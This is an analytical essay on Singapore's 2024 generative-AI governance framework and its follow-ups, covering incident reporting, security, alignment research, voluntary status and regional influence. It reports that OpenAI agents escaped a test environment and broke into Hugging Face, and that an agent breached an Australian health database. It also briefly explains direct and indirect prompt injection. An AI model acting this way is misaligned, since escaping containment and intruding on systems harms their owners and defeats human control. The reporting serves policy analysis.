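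In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but GovAI points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

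Chee (2026), in *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack*, reported that Singapore and other countries had asked large AI companies to tell them about incidents in real time. The requests came after Australia's prime minister revealed in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a national health database in June. Senior Minister K. Shanmugam described the companies as cooperative and the talks as "a work in progress". Singapore was therefore still negotiating for timely notification more than two years after the framework recommended it. Government agencies had received no reports of unsupervised agents attacking their systems, but this is only partly reassuring if developers learn of such attacks first.

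On 28 October Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for sharing incident reports, modelled on aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that countries would begin by agreeing on categories of incident and on what information to share. The pilot would take reports from users as well as developers, including reports of events below existing legal thresholds. Because it would be voluntary, a company or country with something to hide could stay out. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) noted that Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting, gave no timetable and did not say that the pilot would go ahead.

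### Security

The framework's security chapter distinguishes ordinary software flaws, such as a weakness in a supplier's component, from attacks on the model itself. Companies can address the ordinary flaws with existing methods, but attacks on the model are harder to stop because they can be written in plain language. A conventional firewall restricts how computers communicate and looks for predefined patterns, so it may not detect an attack worded as an ordinary sentence in the middle of a long conversation. A prompt injection is direct when someone tells a chatbot to ignore its rules, and indirect when the instruction is hidden in a document the chatbot reads.

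IMDA and the Foundation recommend "security by design", which means considering security at every stage from development to maintenance. This is harder with generative AI because a model may respond differently to the same prompt, so a defence that works once may fail the next time. They also call for new input filters to block unsafe prompts and new forensic tools to search models for hidden malicious code. But a filter that blocked every message about fraud would also block customers trying to report it. The 2026 starter kit therefore has testers check whether safeguards have made an application too cautious to be useful.

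The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore gave more detailed advice in its *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* (2024), which cover AI systems from planning to disposal. The agency later joined IMDA, the Government Technology Agency and Google to test AI agents for about four months. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *AI Agents Sandbox* (2026), the trial showed strong potential for automation but also risks in oversight, cybersecurity and privacy.

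In October 2026 IMDA formed a taskforce of more than 20 leaders and experts to protect the telecommunications and media sector against attackers who use AI. It plans to publish guidelines in the first half of 2027. The framework's security chapter does not cover such attacks because it treats the model as the target. The Hugging Face breach fits that chapter even less well, because the intruders were OpenAI's agents. They broke in to complete a task OpenAI had given them, so a filter for malicious prompts might have had nothing to block.

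### Safety and alignment research

Alignment researchers try to prevent that kind of behaviour. IMDA and the Foundation divide the field into "forward" alignment, which means training a model to behave as intended, and "backward" alignment, which means checking it after training. They take the terms from *AI Alignment*, a 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues.

In 2024 the main method of forward alignment was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers train a second model on people's ratings to predict what they prefer, then train the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. IMDA and the Foundation say that the method has limitations but do not specify them. One is that people can reward only what they can judge, so a persuasive wrong answer may score higher than a clumsy correct one. Some developers use an AI that gives feedback based on principles written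 by people, as Anthropic does in its Constitutional AI method. This makes feedback more efficient and may help people supervise models whose work they could not check unaided. But if the AI judge is biased, the model being trained may learn the bias.

Backward alignment includes testing for dangerous abilities, such as self-replication or long-term planning, early enough to act on the results. It also includes mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers study a model's internal workings to find the source of a problem.

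AI companies were doing most of this research in 2024. IMDA and the Foundation wanted governments to agree on priorities and to share the work through public institutes, because talent and money were limited. Singapore's contribution was the Digital Trust Centre, which opened in 2022 with S$50 million and became the Singapore AI Safety Institute in 2024. The institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes a trial that Singapore's institute led with its American and British counterparts. They tested one model together to learn how institutes in different countries could cooperate.

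The agreement on priorities came in 2025, when Singapore hosted a conference that produced the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed, according to *Strengthening global AI safety*, an article by IMDA staff published by the OECD. MDDI's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* lists the Consensus's three areas as development, assessment and control. Development and assessment roughly match forward and backward alignment. Control means monitoring systems after release and intervening when necessary, which matters most if training and testing have both failed. The research chapter of the framework has no equivalent to control, though the framework's advice on incidents includes continuous monitoring.

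An agenda does not give a small country access to the most advanced models. At a follow-up meeting in May 2026, Teo warned that countries may come to rely on AI systems they "do not control and cannot fully inspect" (*Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, 2026). On 12 June, IMDA signed an agreement with Microsoft to explore ways of testing frontier models. Lee linked the agreement to concern about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself (*Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, 2026). IMDA and Microsoft argued that AI was moving too fast for any single organisation to manage (CNA, *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership*, 2026). The partnership may give IMDA expertise it would struggle to build alone. But Microsoft sells AI products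 and helps steer the AI Verify Foundation, so the partnership does little to make safety research less dependent on the industry.

### AI for public good

The ninth dimension is more about spreading the benefits of AI than limiting its risks. IMDA and the Foundation want everyone to have access to generative AI, and they call for support for small businesses and lessons on using chatbots safely and recognising deepfakes. They want governments to use AI in public services, help their agencies share data responsibly, and work with employers and educational institutions to redesign jobs and retrain workers. They also say that developers and equipment makers should use less energy and that AI's carbon footprint needs to be measured.

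Singapore has pursued many of these aims, which predate the framework. Teo (2026), in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026*, traced the idea of AI for the public good to a speech in 2023, and the government launched its second national AI strategy later that year. By May 2026, the country had 70 AI centres of excellence and had built SEA-LION and MERaLiON, open-source models suited to the region. Wong, who has chaired a National AI Council since February 2026, promised in his National Day Rally speech that year to support workers whose jobs AI disrupts. HRD's *Singapore pledges support to workers hit by AI disruption* quoted him as saying that Singapore would not hold back technologies "simply because they are disruptive".

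There is a reasonable case for including these aims in a governance framework. If IMDA looked only at the risks of using AI, it would overlook the harm of not using it, such as a clinic missing diagnoses that a good tool would have caught. Some of the aims also address real harms, such as emissions and lost jobs, that the other eight dimensions barely cover, apart from an entry for environmental impact on the "food label".

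The main argument against these aims is that nobody can clearly fail to meet them. It is easy to check whether a developer has a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, but hard to say what would count as failing to "democratise" access, or who would have failed. Ministries of education, labour and energy already work on these problems with budgets and legal powers that a voluntary framework lacks. A government could also cite rising AI use as progress under the framework while harder questions, such as the threshold for a severe incident, remained unresolved.

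This objection is convincing for helping small businesses adopt AI, which is ordinary economic policy. It is weaker for jobs and the environment. The accountability chapter covers duties to end-users, but a call-centre worker who loses a job to a chatbot, or a household short of water near a data centre, may never have used the product.

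## Voluntary status and influence

Companies are not legally required to follow the framework. IMDA and Aicadium explained why they preferred guidance in a 2023 discussion paper published with the AI Verify Foundation. Governments were then debating controls on how companies develop models, including limits on access to open-source models. IMDA and Aicadium conceded that a legislature could pass such controls, but they doubted that the controls would work yet and worried that they would hinder innovation. They also thought existing laws could achieve some of the same aims.

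### The argument for guidance

IMDA and Aicadium argued that regulation could be effective only once governments had more capacity and the necessary tools and standards were ready. Their doubt came from the state of testing in 2023, when each developer used its own benchmarks. Generative models were also harder to test than older ones, because a summary or a poem has no single right answer. If a law had required models to be "safe", inspectors would have had no agreed way to check whether a model complied.

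This was a fair description of 2023, but a government can't use it to decide when to stop waiting. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament in February 2026 that testing standards and technical solutions were "still developing". In September, Josephine Teo wrote that the safeguards for advanced AI were "still taking shape" (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). By then IMDA had published a starter kit for testing chatbots, so some of the missing tools existed. The technology had also moved on, and a law written for the chatbots of 2023 would have barely covered AI agents. A defender could cite this as a reason for waiting, but the same reason will probably apply in any year in which the government considers a law.

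The argument about testing also applies to only part of the framework. A regulator would need reliable tests to enforce a maximum rate of false answers, but not to check whether a developer had published all seven kinds of information on the "food label" or given researchers a way to report flaws. Singapore could have made those duties binding in 2024. Developers might have responded with vague entries written by lawyers, but they can do that under a voluntary scheme too, and then nobody can require them to revise the entries.

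MDDI's February answer illustrates the framework's voluntary status. After Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok, the MP Cai Yinzhou asked whether IMDA would require content filters and digital watermarks for high-risk AI tools, and how the ministry would audit models for compliance with the "Model AI Governance Framework". In its written answer, dated 25 February 2026, MDDI described no audit and did not commit to requiring filters or watermarks. It said it offered practical support through guidelines and testing tools, and would update its policies as standards and safeguards matured. Neither Cai nor the ministry specified which of Singapore's model frameworks they meant. The 2024 framework fits Grok best, but all of them are voluntary.

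Even if the government appointed an auditor, compliance with parts of the framework would be hard to assess. For example, it would be hard to fail a company for not having had enough "open dialogue" about copyright. The usual defence of such general wording is that hospitals and banks need different rules, which their own regulators can write. Teo made roughly this argument in 2024. It works for sectors with an active regulator, but it doesn't cover a company that makes, say, a companionship app.

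IMDA and Aicadium suggested that governments could use existing sectoral and data protection laws, updated if necessary, to deal with how companies deploy AI. In October 2025, MDDI (2025) gave parliament the examples of the Personal Data Protection Act, the Workplace Fairness Act and the Broadcasting Act, along with sector-specific guidance. The advantage is that the same rule can apply whether a manager or software rejects a job applicant because of race. For harmful content, the ministry's February answer cited the Codes of Practice for Online Safety and the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, then still "upcoming". The Act is binding, but it helps victims after the harm, and Cai had asked about measures that might prevent it.

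Existing law may also not cover some harms. A language model's output is partly random, so testing and filtering reduce errors without eliminating them, and serious harm can occur even when a company has taken reasonable precautions. In a question that MDDI answered in May 2026, Cai asked whether the ministry was considering strict liability for such cases, under which a company pays for harm whether or not it was careless. The customer who lost S$5,000 might need such a rule if the bank had been careful.

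Supporters of guidance could answer that this is a reason to amend liability law, as IMDA and the Foundation suggested, and does not require a general AI law. They could add that guidance may gain some legal weight without legislation, since a court deciding what a careful company would have done might consult it. Cai also raised this point in August 2026, asking what standard of care applied to companies that deploy AI agents. MDDI began its reply by referring to guidance the government had released in January. If courts did use the guidance this way, its vagueness would become a problem for companies as well as their customers.

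The claim about innovation is harder to assess because IMDA and Aicadium worded it so cautiously. They wrote that "overly restrictive" regulation of open-source models could stifle innovation by hindering collaboration and access. Hardly anyone would dispute that, since a rule that did no such harm would not be overly restrictive. IMDA and Aicadium did not estimate how much harm any particular rule would do. They noted that developers can release a model in many ways, from fully closed, through staged release and hosted access, to fully open. A legislature could therefore regulate some kinds of release and leave others alone.

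A badly designed law might damage some AI projects in Southeast Asia. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) describes two such projects in its January 2025 guide to generative AI. Thai public bodies and their collaborators are training ThaiLLM, an open-source language model, on Thai text, partly to lower costs for local start-ups. The Vietnamese company VinAI trained PhoGPT on more than 102 billion words of Vietnamese because popular models performed poorly in the language. Licence fees and compulsory audits might have stopped either project, but a law that applied only to the most capable models would probably not have affected them.

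Singapore's ministers have become less inclined to treat rules as an obstacle to progress. Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the United Nations in September 2026 that "rules do not stop us or slow us down" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He compared safeguards to the brakes that let someone drive a powerful car quickly. Teo drew a comparison with civil aviation, which would never have grown without passengers' trust. IMDA and the Foundation had used the same idea, that trust leads to adoption, to support a voluntary framework. But passengers' trust rests, as Teo noted, on thousands of standards and regulations, and airlines must follow the regulations.

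Voluntary guidance also depends on companies' goodwill, and those with the least goodwill often need guidance most. A large bank has a reputation to protect and may follow the framework anyway. A small company that wants to launch before its money runs out can skip the testing and disclosures, and its customers may not notice. Business customers could help by refusing to buy from suppliers that disclose nothing, but this would do more to protect people who use a bank's chatbot than people who download an app on their own.

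### Signals of binding rules

In 2026, members of parliament asked when AI guidance would become law. In May, Sylvia Lim asked what would lead the government to turn Singapore's new voluntary framework for AI agents into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors, and MDDI replied in writing. In July, Alex Yeo quoted the government's promise in its updated AI strategy to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective", and asked MDDI which risk factors or thresholds would justify regulation.

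In a later answer about chatbots, the ministry (MDDI) listed three factors: how a technology is deployed, the nature of the harms that may arise and the effectiveness of existing measures. These factors are sensible, but a hospital planning to buy an AI system could not tell from them whether a law was likely.

By October the government was reviewing its position. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that Teo linked the review to the growing autonomy of AI systems. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026) reported that Teo called for a "risk-based and multi-layered approach" that would manage risks and still allow innovation. The review could lead to more guidance rather than a law, so it is a weaker signal than a bill would be.

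Singapore has supported stricter AI oversight internationally than it imposes at home. In September it joined more than 20 countries and the European Union in a declaration led by Finland and Norway. Garekar reported that the signatories called for binding international oversight of frontier models, the most advanced ones, in place of corporate self-regulation. The declaration and the voluntary domestic framework affect different companies, so they are less inconsistent than they look. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and one small country has little power over them. A domestic law would mainly affect businesses that use AI, which the government wants more of. In *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, Lee (2026) reported that Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How said Singapore should become "exceptionally good" at turning AI capability into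 economic and social value rather than accumulate capacity.

### The ASEAN guide

ASEAN's guide is the clearest case of the framework's influence abroad. ASEAN organised its policy recommendations under the same nine headings, in the same order, that IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation had published eight months earlier. It calls them "ecosystem dimensions" and, like the framework, models shared responsibility on cloud computing practice and compares disclosure to a food label.

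ASEAN took its list of six risks from its own general AI guide of 2024, and most of them resemble the six in the 2023 discussion paper by IMDA and Aicadium. ASEAN illustrates hallucination with wrong medical advice and insecure software code, two examples that IMDA and Aicadium had also used. The main difference is that IMDA and Aicadium counted values and alignment among their six risks, while ASEAN covered the subject in a separate discussion of longer-term dangers.

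In the executive summary, ASEAN says that its recommendations draw on "global leading practices" and does not name Singapore's framework as a model. The evidence of borrowing is that the two documents have the same nine headings in the same order, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But Singapore is a member of ASEAN and may well have helped to write the guide, whose introduction gives the economic potential of generative AI in Singapore dollars. The guide shows that Singapore's neighbours were willing to accept the framework's structure in a joint document. It would be stronger evidence of influence if a government had chosen the nine dimensions without Singapore's involvement.

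The recommendations under the headings differ more than the headings do, because ASEAN was writing for policymakers at the regional level:

| Dimension | Singapore's framework (2024) | ASEAN's guide (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Companies divide duties in advance; indemnities, updated laws and perhaps no-fault insurance provide redress | Governments, companies and civil society develop a common understanding of shared responsibility |
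| Data | Regulators explain how privacy law applies; interested parties discuss copyright; governments help to assemble representative datasets | Member states share datasets in regional languages and develop common approaches to personal data and data governance |
| Trusted Development and Deployment | Companies adopt safety practices and publish a "food label"; makers of high-risk models disclose more to governments | Member states write regional guidelines and agree on common items for disclosure |

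ASEAN's guide leaves out some of the most contentious material. Its accountability recommendation does not cover indemnities, product liability or insurance. It lists intellectual property infringement as one of the six risks, but neither of its two data recommendations proposes a position on copyright. These omissions may have made the guide easier for governments with different laws to accept.

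It also added a discussion of frontier and systemic risks. The frontier risks include help with making biological weapons, loss of human control, and AI agents that pursue goals harmful to people. The systemic risks include job losses and the energy and water that data centres consume. IMDA and the Foundation had mentioned catastrophic risks only briefly. But ASEAN presented the frontier risks as matters for future consideration and reported a broad consensus that existing technology could not escape human control. That reassurance is less convincing since OpenAI agents escaped their test environment in 2026, although they had not become fully independent of people.

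ASEAN chose four use cases to show the recommendations in practice: ThaiLLM, PhoGPT, the consulting firm Accenture's internal programme for responsible AI, and Singapore's Project Moonshot. The two language models are good examples of the work on local-language data that IMDA and the Foundation had recommended. But they are not evidence that the framework led to this work, since researchers in both countries had their own reasons to want models that understood their languages.

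The ASEAN guide, the framework's best-documented effect abroad so far, is also voluntary. ASEAN presents the guide's recommendations as "areas for ASEAN to explore" and suggests that talks on shared responsibility might lead to a voluntary set of principles.

### Small states, NIST and the G7

Singapore and Rwanda launched an *AI Playbook for Small States* in September 2024 through the Digital Forum of Small States, a group that Singapore convenes. Small governments have good reason to share advice, because few can afford a large staff of AI specialists. Like the ASEAN guide, though, the playbook is weak evidence of the framework's influence, because Singapore helped to write it and any overlap might just be IMDA repeating its own ideas. A national policy in another small state that credited the framework would be much better evidence.

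In October 2023, IMDA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) jointly published a mapping between AI Verify and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The mapping helps companies see where the two overlap, so they can avoid duplicating work. It shows that the two are compatible, but not that one influenced the other. It also appeared three months before the draft of the 2024 framework, so it cannot show that NIST used the nine dimensions.

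Foreign and international work has also influenced Singapore's. In 2023, IMDA and Aicadium named NIST's framework and the OECD's AI principles among the foundations for their own proposals, and they cited the Hiroshima AI Process, a programme of the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies, on the importance of evaluation. ASEAN recommends that any regional principles on shared responsibility align, where useful, with the Hiroshima process's code of conduct for AI developers. It also wants regional guidelines to be compatible with the work of ISO, NIST and the OECD. Because so many sources are shared, a similar passage in a foreign document is weak evidence of where its writers found the idea.

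### The framework for AI agents

Teo announced a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* at Davos in January 2026, two years after the draft of the generative AI framework appeared there. IMDA developed the new framework and updated it in May and June. MLex's *Singapore unveils first model governance framework for agentic AI* (2026) summarises the framework's concerns as AI agents' autonomy, their access to sensitive data and their ability to act in the real world.

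Conventus Law describes four pillars. Suppose the bank replaces its chatbot with an agent that can close deposits as well as answer questions about them. The pillars might then apply like this:

- organisational governance: the bank decides which tasks the agent may do and names a manager who answers for it
- technical safeguards: the agent can open only the account of the customer it is serving, and the system logs every action
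- human oversight: an employee approves any closure that would cost the customer more than a set amount
- end-user enablement: customers learn what the agent can do on their behalf and how to stop it

Marketing-Interactive's *IMDA sets guardrails for agentic AI with new framework* reports that IMDA's guidance on agentic AI is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, and that people remain accountable for the agents' decisions. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation wrote the 2024 framework for governments and researchers as well.

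The newer framework therefore has more in common with Singapore's original guidance for companies, and MLex and Marketing-Interactive report that it builds on that 2020 framework. It shares some themes with the 2024 framework, such as accountability and the role of end-users, but these were already in the 2020 guidance on internal governance and customer relations, and there is no documentation that they were borrowed from the 2024 framework. IMDA may have returned to the older approach because a company has more control over what its agent is allowed to do than over the data someone else used to train the underlying model.

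There is no official record of how many companies follow the 2024 framework, because companies do not have to register or report. When Cai asked about compliance in February 2026, the ministry gave no figures. Researchers could survey companies, but many already filtered outputs and tested their models before May 2024, so they might truthfully report following the framework without having changed anything. To measure the framework's effect, a researcher would need to know what companies did before and after reading it, and ideally what similar companies did without it.

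### The United Nations proposal

In the speech to the United Nations on 26 September 2026, Balakrishnan said that countries should explore "all options", including a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention is a treaty that sets out broad principles and creates institutions, as the UN's climate convention did, and leaves much of the detail to later agreements. Balakrishnan also suggested an international body that could set common technical standards for AI, citing the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency as examples. Balakrishnan believed it was too late to halt AI development because of the rivalry between the great powers and the money at stake.

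Although the proposal is also called a "framework", a treaty would bind the states that joined it, while the 2024 framework is voluntary. Garekar reports no reference to the 2024 document in the speech. Balakrishnan called for rigorous testing before deployment, as IMDA and the Foundation had, but many governments that have never used the nine dimensions also call for it. His calls for clear limits on autonomous systems and for ways to intervene when they misbehave are closer to the 2026 guidance on agents.

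Two days before the speech, Tan Kiat How had told a business forum that countries could agree on how to evaluate models, when to require extra safeguards and how to report incidents, even if they regulated AI differently. All three subjects appear in the 2024 framework, but Lee's account of Tan's remarks does not mention the framework either. Teo did refer to Singapore's model frameworks that month in the post about aviation, listing them with AI Verify and the Singapore AI Safety Institute as part of the country's work on safeguards, but the reference was unrelated to a treaty.
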